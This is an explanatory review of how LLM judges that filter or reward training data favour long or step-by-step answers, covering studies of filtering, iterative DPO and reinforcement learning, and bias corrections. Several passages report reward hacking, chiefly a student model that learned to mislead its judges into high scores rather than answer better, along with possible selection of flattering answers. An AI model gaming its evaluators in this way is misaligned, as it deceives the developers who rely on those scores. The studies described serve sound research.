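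| Solution chosen | Judge's average score (0–10) | Average error of the chosen solutions | Student's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.86 | 2.33 | 1.96 |
| Longest | 6.10 | 2.27 | 1.94 |
| Closest to the median answer | 5.78 | 1.83 | 1.93 |
| Ranked first by the judge | 6.55 | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| Passed physics checks | 7.51 | 0.83 | 1.81 |

The judge scored the longest solutions slightly higher than randomly chosen ones. Their predictions were also slightly more accurate, measured by error in percentage points of efficiency, so the higher scores don't by themselves show a length bias. Training on the longest solutions made almost no difference to the student.

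Training on the solutions the judge preferred reduced the student's error by about 4% compared with random choice. The median rule picked solutions with more accurate predictions than the judge did, but the student learned less from them. The judge's choices therefore seem to reflect something useful in the reasoning besides the final number. However, the differences are small, and each seems to come from a single training run.

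The physics checks reduced the error by about 8%. They accepted the first solution whose prediction was physically possible and within one percentage point of the measured value. Recipes with no passing solution were dropped, which left about 8,000 examples. Oddly, the accepted solutions scored higher with the judge (7.51) than the ones it had ranked first (6.55). Dropping recipes may have raised the average by removing those that were hardest to reason about, and inconsistent scoring could explain some of the gap.

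Keeping all 12 solutions to every recipe did not help on this task. A student trained on the resulting 120,000 examples had an error of 1.98, slightly worse than a student trained on one random solution per recipe. In the maths and image experiments, training on more answers per question had generally worked at least as well as training on fewer. Hyun and colleagues suggest that inaccurate numbers matter more here because a prediction can be slightly wrong, whereas a multiple-choice or competition answer is either right or wrong.

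### Filtering out failed attempts

Filtering with a judge showed its clearest benefit over unfiltered data on tasks with no answer key. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on websites, such as editing a page or finding an order. Gemini 3 Pro attempted 3,000 tasks. A second copy of Gemini, given hints about the expected result, judged whether each attempt had succeeded and approved 2,322.

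The student, Qwen3.5 9B, completed 31.0% of 381 test tasks before training, 37.0% after training on nearly all the attempts, and 41.5% after training on the approved ones. The approved set was smaller, so extra data cannot explain its higher score. The student also reached 37.0% with only 715 approved attempts, less than a quarter of the number in the unfiltered set.

The gain of 4.5 points is about 17 tasks, and the other results suggest some noise. For example, one set of 600 approved attempts gave 37.8%, slightly more than the 715. Lù and Reddy have not measured how often their judge approves failed attempts. Still, a benefit from filtering is easier to understand here than in the maths experiments, where Toshniwal and colleagues had already used the known answers to remove wrong solutions, so their judge had only subtler faults to find. The web judge had to find the failures itself, and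 it rejected almost a quarter of the attempts.

This filter may well have made the training examples shorter. Lù and Reddy note that failed attempts tend to take more steps, because the agent keeps trying before it gives up. A judge that only follows its prompt can therefore lower the average length, which a developer might mistake for a bias towards short answers.

The written reasoning in the examples helped the student more than the filter did. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the 2,322 approved attempts and left only the actions, the student's success rate fell from 41.5% to 33.6%. But longer reasoning did not help the teacher, Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had set it to reason briefly, and it completed more tasks that way than with its default setting in all six web environments. They suggest that concise reasoning may be easier for a student to learn from, or that the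 teacher may make more mistakes when it deliberates for too long. The teacher's success rates directly support the second explanation but do not test the first, which would require comparing long and short reasoning attached to the same actions.

A judge filter also beat random selection in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3 8B answered questions from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five properties. One property, fluency, covers clarity and presentation. Another, informativeness, covers whether an answer includes the "essential steps and intermediate calculations", so the filter favours visible working by design.

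The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the top 10% of answers, then the top 20% and so on, and compared each model with one trained on a random set of the same size. Models trained on the high-scoring sets were generally better, although those trained on random sets sometimes matched them in the middle of the range. Small classifiers that predict the judge's scores from the internal activity of Qwen3 1.7B filtered the data about as well as DeepSeek-V3, with much less compute.

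The experiment does not separate the benefit of visible steps from the benefit of correct answers. The filters ranked every answer that Llama 3 8B gave, including wrong ones, and three of the five properties concern logic, factual accuracy and faithfulness to the question. Filtering with an answer key might have produced much of the same improvement. The DeepSeek-V3 filter's top 10% on GSM8K may also be an arbitrary choice from a much larger group of equally rated answers. The published score counts imply that at least half of the GSM8K answers scored 4 or 5 on all five properties, and these answers would all tie if the filter counts passes as the classifiers do.

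### Accuracy and the form of the student's answers

All seven studies mainly report accuracy, task success or prediction error, which don't show whether the student's answers became longer, more heavily divided into steps or less like code. Toshniwal and colleagues report the length of the solutions they trained on, but not of those their students wrote. Lù and Reddy give one example in which the trained student finished a task in two actions, while the untrained one took ten and returned the wrong order. Their success rates don't show whether the trained student usually took fewer actions.

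The studies provide even less evidence about the use of code. The programming benchmarks in Guha and colleagues' experiments test whether a student can write a program when asked for one, not whether it uses code to solve maths problems. In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, all the solutions were chains of thought, so no filter could have changed the balance between prose and programs. The same group's previous dataset, OpenMathInstruct-1, contained 1.8 million solutions that used code. Combining solutions to the same questions from both datasets would create a pool in which a judge's preference for prose or code could change what the student learns.

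The missing measurements matter for cost as well as bias. Students trained on general instruction data tend to write longer answers when their training answers are longer. If the maths students did the same, those trained on the verbose format would have written answers up to 40% longer, which are more expensive to generate, even though they solved fewer problems.

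## Repeated training on answers chosen by a judge

A judge's preference can have a much larger effect when the student repeatedly writes its own candidate answers and trains on the ones the judge prefers. Each round starts from the kind of answer the previous round encouraged, so a slight preference for length or visible steps can add up. Answers grew longer in most of the experiments that measured length, but some methods prevented this, and in one experiment answers became much shorter.

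### How one round leads to the next

In the pencil problem from earlier, the student writes four solutions, which differ because it samples its words with some randomness. The judge scores all four. The developer keeps the best one, or the best and the worst as a pair, and does the same for thousands of other prompts. The student trains on these answers, then writes four new solutions in the next round.

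If the judge slightly favours numbered steps, the solutions it selects will have a few more steps than the student usually writes. After training on them, the student typically writes solutions with that many steps, and random variation produces some with even more. The judge can then select those, although no solution in the first round had as many. Filtering a fixed pool once can't have this effect, because even a judge with a strong preference for length can't select an answer longer than the longest one in the pool.

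Some illustrative numbers show how quickly this could matter. Suppose that the logarithm of answer length has a standard deviation of 0.3 among answers to the same prompt, and that the judge's score has a correlation of 0.3 with it. The best of four random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so one round multiplies the typical length by

exp(0.3 × 1.03 × 0.3) ≈ 1.10

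If the student fully reproduces this shift and nothing else changes, its answers are 45% longer after four rounds and about two and a half times as long after ten. Picking the longest of the original four answers once, regardless of quality, would make answers only 36% longer. A weak preference repeated over four rounds can therefore lengthen answers more than the most extreme single selection.

Growth may not continue at this rate, however. Training on selected answers can make a student's answers more alike, which leaves the judge less variation to choose from. If the spread halved after every round, the total growth would never exceed about 20%. The preference may also weaken, since Ye and colleagues found that some judges became less favourable to very long answers.

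### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Most repeated training uses stronger methods than SFT. DPO makes the better answer in each training pair more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that received high rewards.

For a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

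−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the student's probability for an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β controls how closely the student stays to its starting point, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the student learns mainly from the differences between them. SFT on the chosen answers alone would teach the student to write answers of about the same length. But if the chosen answers are usually longer than the rejected ones, DPO can teach it to keep making its answers longer.

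A small experiment in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) shows how strongly DPO can amplify a judge's preference, in this case for shorter answers. A model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote short Chinese essays, and a judge compared pairs that differed by at most 100 characters. It chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which it gave consistent verdicts. After one run of DPO on 240 pairs, the model's median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, a larger drop than the length difference within any training pair, even though the prompt asked for about 300 characters. When the essays in each pair differed by no more than 30 characters, the median still fell to 121, which Qian attributes to the judge's preference for a colloquial style that tends to be brief. The experiment used only 32 prompts and one judge, and every run restarted from the same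 model, so it does not show how the effect accumulates over rounds.

Reinforcement learning has no cut-off. Any difference in reward can affect training, including one too small to move an example past a filter's threshold. The student also writes new answers at every step, so a long run resembles hundreds of small rounds. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The student then maximises

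E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and KL measures how much the student's probabilities have changed. The penalty slows any drift, but it doesn't distinguish better answers from merely longer ones.

### Early evidence on length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reward models for general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). They then sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared average rewards within each band. Gains within a band could not come from a shift to longer answers.

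| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after it | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens when picking the longest of eight earlier answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Win rate over the earlier model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the earlier model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

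On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length mattered less on Stack, possibly because answers there were already near the length limit before training. Rewarding answers only for being close to a target length produced about the same win rates as using the learned reward models.

Compared with one-off selection of the longest of eight answers (fourth row), reinforcement learning produced much longer answers on WebGPT but shorter ones on RLCD. Repeated training can therefore make answers longer than those sampled from the original model, but it doesn't always. OpenAI models judged the comparisons used for the win rates. They may have favoured longer answers, but they didn't simply reward length, since the longest-of-eight answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

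In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model being trained was also the judge that chose the answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first learned from human-written answers and examples of grading. It then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair for DPO, unless they tied. The first model's 3,964 pairs trained the second model, whose 6,942 pairs trained the third.

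On AlpacaEval, the three models' answers averaged 1,092, 1,552 and 2,552 characters, in order of training. Length grew by 42% and then by 64%, although the larger number of pairs may have contributed to the second increase. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. Answers grew longer even though the grading prompt reserved its top mark for those without "extraneous information".

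Some of the improvement was probably real. In blind comparisons on 50 instructions, Yuan and colleagues themselves also favoured the later models more strongly over a model trained only by SFT. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.27% to 57.70% between the first and third models, and they acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rates.

Other work from 2024 found clearer signs of a problem by the third round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of DPO without a length penalty produced answers about three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-corrected win rate was far below the raw one. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 8B student trained on an LLM judge's choices rose from 20.30% to 21.80% and then fell to 16.86%. The researchers suspect that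 reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

### Training judges and a stronger reference judge

A rising score from the training judge can't show whether the answers are improving, so Liu, Yu and colleagues used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training a student model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the student's answers to new prompts.

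When the training judge did not reason, its scores climbed towards 9 while the reference judge's scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose. The reference judge's scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The table compares four kinds of judge. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, which measures how closely a judge matched the reference judge on a fixed set of answers.

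| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Did reference scores stay high as training went on? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained first on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

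The judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the successful reasoning judge did, but its students still got low reference scores. Testing a judge on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to its effect in repeated training, because the student starts writing kinds of answers that weren't in the test.

When the researchers read the outputs from even the successful case, they found that the student had learned to mislead its judges into giving high marks rather than to answer requests better. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also preferred this student's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Disagreement between two judges can reveal a problem, but agreement doesn't prove that the answers are good.

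*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such divergence with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

It defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias term during training. In the earlier model of a judge's score, aQ + bL plus noise, this term is bL, which grows whenever answers get longer, even if b, the judge's preference for length, stays the same.

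### Length drift in 2026

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on legal and financial questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the total determined the reward. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. This happened with every judge they tried, so one judge's particular bias can't explain it. The training had no effective KL penalty to restrain the growth. The researchers could not tell whether the added text was useful or padding.

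The form of the criteria may be part of the cause. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required particular content, but not more of those that required something to be absent. This is a correlation, but it is plausible because each extra sentence is another chance to include required content.

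This kind of growth can make answers worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a judge given the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges not given them preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, less factually correct and worse overall.

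Repeated training does not always make answers longer. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that all started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. After three rounds of one iterative method, answers averaged 3,249 characters with one scoring model and 1,969 with another of the same size. The paper's own method, which divides the score into three parts and prevents any one from dominating, averaged 1,600 characters after three passes through the prompts, compared with 1,837 for ordinary DPO. It also had the highest length-corrected win rate. However, its training answers were limited to 512 tokens, which may have helped keep its answers short.

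A length penalty can also limit answer length. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DPO raised the average answer length on one benchmark from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens, while reinforcement learning with a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty brought it to 1,220. However, penalising one feature can lead a student to exploit another. Answers can also become much shorter without a length penalty. When Plesner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on medical questions with a weak judge, its answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

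### Limits for one-off filtering

These growth rates don't apply to a single filter followed by SFT. The filter chooses from answers that already exist, so the student can't try new forms and get scores for them. The strategies that misled the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment emerged only after hundreds of steps of such feedback. SFT also doesn't train the student against rejected answers.

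Some of the growth in length may come from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the judge. GRPO, a common algorithm, can spread the penalty for a bad answer over all its tokens, so a longer bad answer receives a smaller penalty per token. *R²PO* (2026) reports that GRPO increased the average length of wrong answers to school maths problems from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. SFT on filtered examples has no equivalent effect. Several of the experiments also used reward models, whose biases may differ from those of a prompted judge.

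When a developer filters a pool, trains a student on it, and then has that student write the next pool, the filtering repeats. Answers could therefore get longer with each round even without DPO or reinforcement learning, though probably more slowly than with them.

Yuan and colleagues made the closest direct comparison. They added 11,254 answers that their model had graded 5 out of 5 to the model's SFT data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting student to the original SFT model in 29% of comparisons and preferred the original in 30%. The student trained with DPO on 3,964 pairs won 49.2% and lost 14.5%. Adding the filtered answers therefore had little effect on GPT-4's preference, but the comparison did not measure whether it changed the length or form of the student's answers.

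## Correcting the scores and testing a filter

A developer who suspects that a judge favours long or step-by-step answers can adjust its scores, change how it grades, or change the rule that turns scores into a training set. Each approach can reduce the measured bias, but few researchers have checked whether this also produces a better student, and some corrections do harm.

### Removing length from a win rate

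The best-known correction was designed for a leaderboard, not a data filter. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the ordinary AlpacaEval verdicts, in which the judge compares a tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic( θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γₓ )

Here θ is the tested model's overall strength relative to the baseline, d is the length difference between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly they affect the verdict. Because tanh levels off, extra words matter less when one answer is already much longer. The last term accounts for the difficulty γₓ of instruction x and the tested model's sensitivity ψ to that difficulty.

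To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose the length term for one instruction is 0.6 and the other terms add up to zero. The predicted chance of winning is 65% with the length term and 50% without it.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to influence through length. When one version of GPT-4 was asked for concise or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

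Both this method and AdapAlpaca, the length-matched benchmark by Hu and colleagues, are based on the assumption that a fair comparison is between answers of equal length. The regression also has to separate answers that lose because they are short from short answers that lose because they are bad, and it can fail to do so. To exploit this weakness, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only good answers of about the baseline's length intact. The regression attributed the losses to length, and the corrected win rate was 25.9%, against a raw 3.7%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

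A data filter needs a corrected score for each example, not a win rate for a whole model. A developer could regress the scores in a pool on answer length and subtract the part that length predicts. ASLEC-CASL, described earlier, does something similar for log-probability scores and step length.

### Answers that need to be long

Subtracting everything that length predicts from a score removes some of the effect of quality along with the bias. In the earlier model, where a judge's score is aQ + bL plus noise, regressing the score on length alone gives a slope of b + a × r, where r is the correlation between quality and length. Only b is bias, and a × r reflects longer answers being better on average.

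The table applies this to the two judges from the earlier example, whose scores both correlate with length at 0.3. The developer keeps the top 17.75% of the pool. The figures are in standard deviations.

| Judge responds mostly to | Correction | Rise in average quality | Rise in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | None | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Quality | Subtract only the bias | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Quality | Subtract all dependence on length | 0.77 | 0 |
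| Length | None | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Length | Subtract only the bias | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Length | Subtract all dependence on length | 0.19 | 0 |

Removing all dependence on length from the scores lowers the average quality of the selection with both judges. With the first judge, the correction takes 0.6 points from an answer two standard deviations longer than average, but only 0.12 of those points are bias. A proof or a repair manual may need that length, and the correction can push it below the cut-off.

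Subtracting only the bias still lowers the quality of the selected answers somewhat, because longer answers in this pool are better on average and a preference for length selects some of them. The correction can still be worthwhile if the developer wants the student to learn from short correct answers too. Estimating b requires pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality. An easier compromise is to compare each answer's length with the typical length for its task, so that a proof is not marked down for being longer than a translation.

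### Changing how the judge grades

Telling the judge to ignore length is the easiest change, but it altered few verdicts in Hou and colleagues' study. Yang, Bao and colleagues ran a harder test in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025). They paired correct GSM8K solutions with a weak model's wrong ones, then cut each correct solution down to its final answer, leaving about 2 tokens against 139 for the wrong solution. Llama 3.1 70B chose the correct answer in 56.2% of these pairs, and in 57.6% when the prompt told it to avoid the bias.

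Other judges varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a bare correct answer, such as "118," over a long wrong solution in 76.0% of pairs and GPT-4o in 71.6%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in only 22.6% and Llama 3.1 8B in 20.2%. Cutting the correct solution down to its answer removed the working as well as the length, so the test doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Yang and colleagues correct biased verdicts with a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It takes the question, the candidate answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis and labels the verdict as biased or unbiased. If the label is "biased", the judge receives the analysis and produces a new verdict. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit on rounds. The researchers trained detectors of four sizes on about 1,670 analyses by a stronger reasoning model, keeping only those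 with the correct label.

The 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy on the bare-answer pairs by an average of 37.2 percentage points across eight judges. GPT-4o reached 91.2% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.0%. The label without the written analysis raised GPT-4o only to 76.4%.

The detector may succeed partly by solving the problems. It is a reasoning model, and an analysis that explains why the long solution is wrong would help any judge. That help is useful, but it differs from stopping length from affecting the judge's choice between two correct answers. On length-related tests from two outside benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy by only one or two points. A 14-billion-parameter version raised it from 68.1% to 79.2% on one benchmark and from 70.5% to 77.3% on the other.

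A bias detector can also become biased. Yang and colleagues trained another version of their detector on labels without analyses. It did well on the original test but scored zero on new pairs in which the longer answer was always correct. It had apparently learned that choosing a long answer is a mistake. The version trained on analyses remained accurate on the same pairs.

The detector costs about $0.0024 per example, or roughly $125 for a pool the size of Alpaca. However, Yang and colleagues tested it on choices between answers, so a filter that grades answers one at a time would need a different version.

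### Correcting noisy scores

Some ratings are simply wrong, like the 5 that GPT-4 gave to the short sentence about the canoe. Pang and colleagues designed their selection method, DS2, to find and correct such errors. It describes a judge's errors with a score-transition matrix:

Tᵢⱼ = P(the judge gives score j | the true score is i)

With scores from 0 to 5, T has six rows and six columns. A perfect judge would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Nobody knows the true scores, so DS2 estimates T from the ratings of similar texts. It assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours, measured by embeddings, have the same true score. If pₖ is the share of the pool with true score k, two neighbours receive scores i and j with probability

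P(i, j) = Σₖ pₖ Tₖᵢ Tₖⱼ

The observed frequencies of single scores, pairs and triples provide enough equations to estimate both T and the true share of examples at each score. Bayes' rule then gives the share of wrong ratings at each score. Suppose 5% of examples deserve a 5, the judge gives a 5 to 60% of those, and it gives a 5 to 6% of the whole pool. Then 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.5, so half of its 5s are right and the rest are wrong. DS2 takes the half that agree least with their neighbours and replaces their scores with ones inferred from the neighbours' scores.

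DS2 ranks examples by corrected score and breaks ties by distance from their nearest neighbours, putting unusual examples first. Ties are common because there are only six possible scores, so this diversity term decides much of the selection.

In their main experiment, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples chosen by each rule. The table shows the model's average result on five benchmarks.

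| Selection rule | Ratings by Llama 3.1 8B | Ratings by GPT-4o-mini | Ratings by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only (AlpaGasus method) | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| High scores and diversity | 59.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| Corrected scores and diversity | 60.2 | 61.4 | 61.1 |

Random selection averaged 57.4 over three draws, and the full pool gave 57.7. Selecting by high scores alone beat random selection by only about one point. Switching to DS2's selection rule, which includes a diversity term, added 1.1 to 2.1 points, and correcting the scores added 0.4 to 1.2.

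Choosing the longest examples gave an average score of only 50.4, but the whole shortfall came from TyDiQA, a benchmark that tests question answering in several languages. The score there was 23.0, compared with 61.1 for random selection. TyDiQA measures overlap with a reference answer, so long-winded answers may have lowered the score. On the other four benchmarks, choosing the longest examples worked slightly better than choosing at random.

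DS2 does not reliably correct length bias. It assumes that T is the same for every example, but a judge with a length bias makes different errors on long and short answers. If a long answer's neighbours are also long, the judge may overrate all of them, and DS2 will treat the agreement between their scores as a sign of accuracy. The rating prompt also rewards informativeness and complexity, which may favour longer answers.

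A low score doesn't make an example useless. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to combine and rewrite 123,786 examples with corrected scores of 0 to 2 into 54,888 new ones. For all three base models, students trained on the new examples had higher average results than students trained on the full pool. Part of the gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's writing rather than from the original examples. The method excludes executable code and tables before rewriting, so it could make a shortage of code worse.

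### Selecting within groups

Another option is to leave the scores alone and compare only similar examples. The developer divides the pool by task, format and length, then sets a separate cut-off for each group:

S = {x : G(x) ≥ τ_g(x)}

G(x) is the judge's score for example x, and g(x) is the example's group. If the developer keeps the same share of every group, a penalty that applies equally to all programs doesn't change which programs the developer keeps, because each is ranked only against other programs. In AlpaGasus, this rule would have kept about 127 coding examples instead of 85.

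Grouping answers by length is less exact, because answers within a band still differ in length. But if the lengths (or their logarithms) follow a normal distribution, five bands with equal numbers of answers leave only about 10% of the variance within bands, so there is much less length variation to influence the judge.

Keeping an equal share of each group preserves the pool's original mix, which may not be good. Wettig and colleagues found that most of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit came from changing the mix, so a rule that kept the original proportions would probably have lost much of that benefit. They got their best results by choosing the proportions deliberately and using the filter only within groups.

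Taking an equal share from each group also keeps the best examples from a group in which every answer is poor. A minimum score for the whole pool would exclude them, but any bias in the scores would again affect which examples pass. In very small groups, a few odd ratings can determine the cut-off. Dubois and colleagues tested a grouped correction for win rates, which averaged the results for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's. Cutting most answers short raised the win rate by 40.8 points under this correction and by 8.5 points under their regression.

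### When a correction moves the problem

Removing one preference leaves the others in place, and they can then matter more. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

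| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. It is less clear that greater confidence explains the 15-point loss in accuracy, because the penalty may have lowered accuracy directly by shortening answers and removing useful reasoning.

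Lamparth and colleagues also show why testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can't reveal such damage. In their simplest case, an answer has a length, a quality and some irrelevant feature such as a confident tone, and the reward is the sum of all three. Removing length from the reward changes the trained model's averages by

change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

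Here cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If that model's longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length makes the trained model worse. If its shorter answers tend to sound more confident, removing the reward also makes the trained model sound more confident. Both results depend on the starting model, so the same correction can help one model and harm another even though the corrected scores on a fixed test set are identical.

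The researchers also retested an existing correction that fits one relation between length and reward across all prompts. On AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average size of this correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and on GSM8K all five favoured longer ones. One model's accuracy at picking the best GSM8K solution fell by 3.6 points. A near-zero correlation in a mixed pool of answers can therefore hide opposite length preferences on different tasks.

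Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases had enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. Twelve of them reported that the trained model had improved, but not whether other unwanted features had changed.

The paper does not test filtering, and a single filter followed by SFT puts far less pressure on the student than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. The mechanism could still apply, because a filter whose scores ignore length ranks examples by whatever else affects the scores. In 14,375 answers to people asking whether they had behaved badly, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. A filter that overcorrected for length would favour short answers, so it might select more flattery.

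### Do scores predict which data help?

A correction may improve the scores without making them better at predicting what the student model will learn. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) test that prediction directly. For each of six subjects, they fine-tuned three base models on each of 8 to 14 public datasets, tested the resulting students on benchmarks, and correlated their performance with the datasets' average quality scores.

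Most of the judge-based scorers in the test are small models that imitate a larger model's ratings, so they are practical to run on whole datasets. The table shows the absolute value of the average correlation.

| Scorer | General | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuRating, required expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Deita-Quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
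| FineWeb-Edu | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Distributional Alignment Score | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

No judge-based scorer was reliable across subjects. A large correlation doesn't always mean that a scorer works, because some scored datasets higher when they produced worse student models. Liang and colleagues say that the QuRating expertise score worked well for maths and science but failed on medicine, so its correlation for medicine, given as 0.65, is probably negative.

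Liang and colleagues' own Distributional Alignment Score did best overall. It measures how closely a dataset's embeddings resemble those of a reference dataset on the target subject, without using a judge. This gives it an advantage in the test, because most of the candidate datasets for the specialised subjects were about something else.

With only eight datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The test also compares whole datasets, whereas a filter chooses among examples within one, so a score could be poor at comparing datasets and still be useful for filtering.

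Another part of the benchmark shows why training a student model is necessary. Liang and colleagues used 12 methods to turn textbooks into maths examples and added each resulting set to the same general instruction data. Every set lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average maths score, from 11.7 to between 5.8 and 11.0.

### A test a developer can run

The developer first measures the preferences of the filter's judge on answers of known quality. The developer takes several hundred problems with checkable answers and writes each correct solution as a bare result, as numbered steps and as a program. A fourth version, with all the working in one line, would help show whether a low score for the bare result comes from its shortness or its missing reasoning. A script checks the results and runs the code. The judge then grades each version separately, using the filter's prompt.

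The most useful result is the share of each version's answers that reach the cut-off. With 400 problems, if two versions get different pass-or-fail outcomes on a fifth of them, a gap in pass rates of about five percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Grading some answers twice shows how much the judge's scores vary for the same answer. Including wrong solutions written in the same forms shows whether steps help the judge find errors or only make it more lenient.

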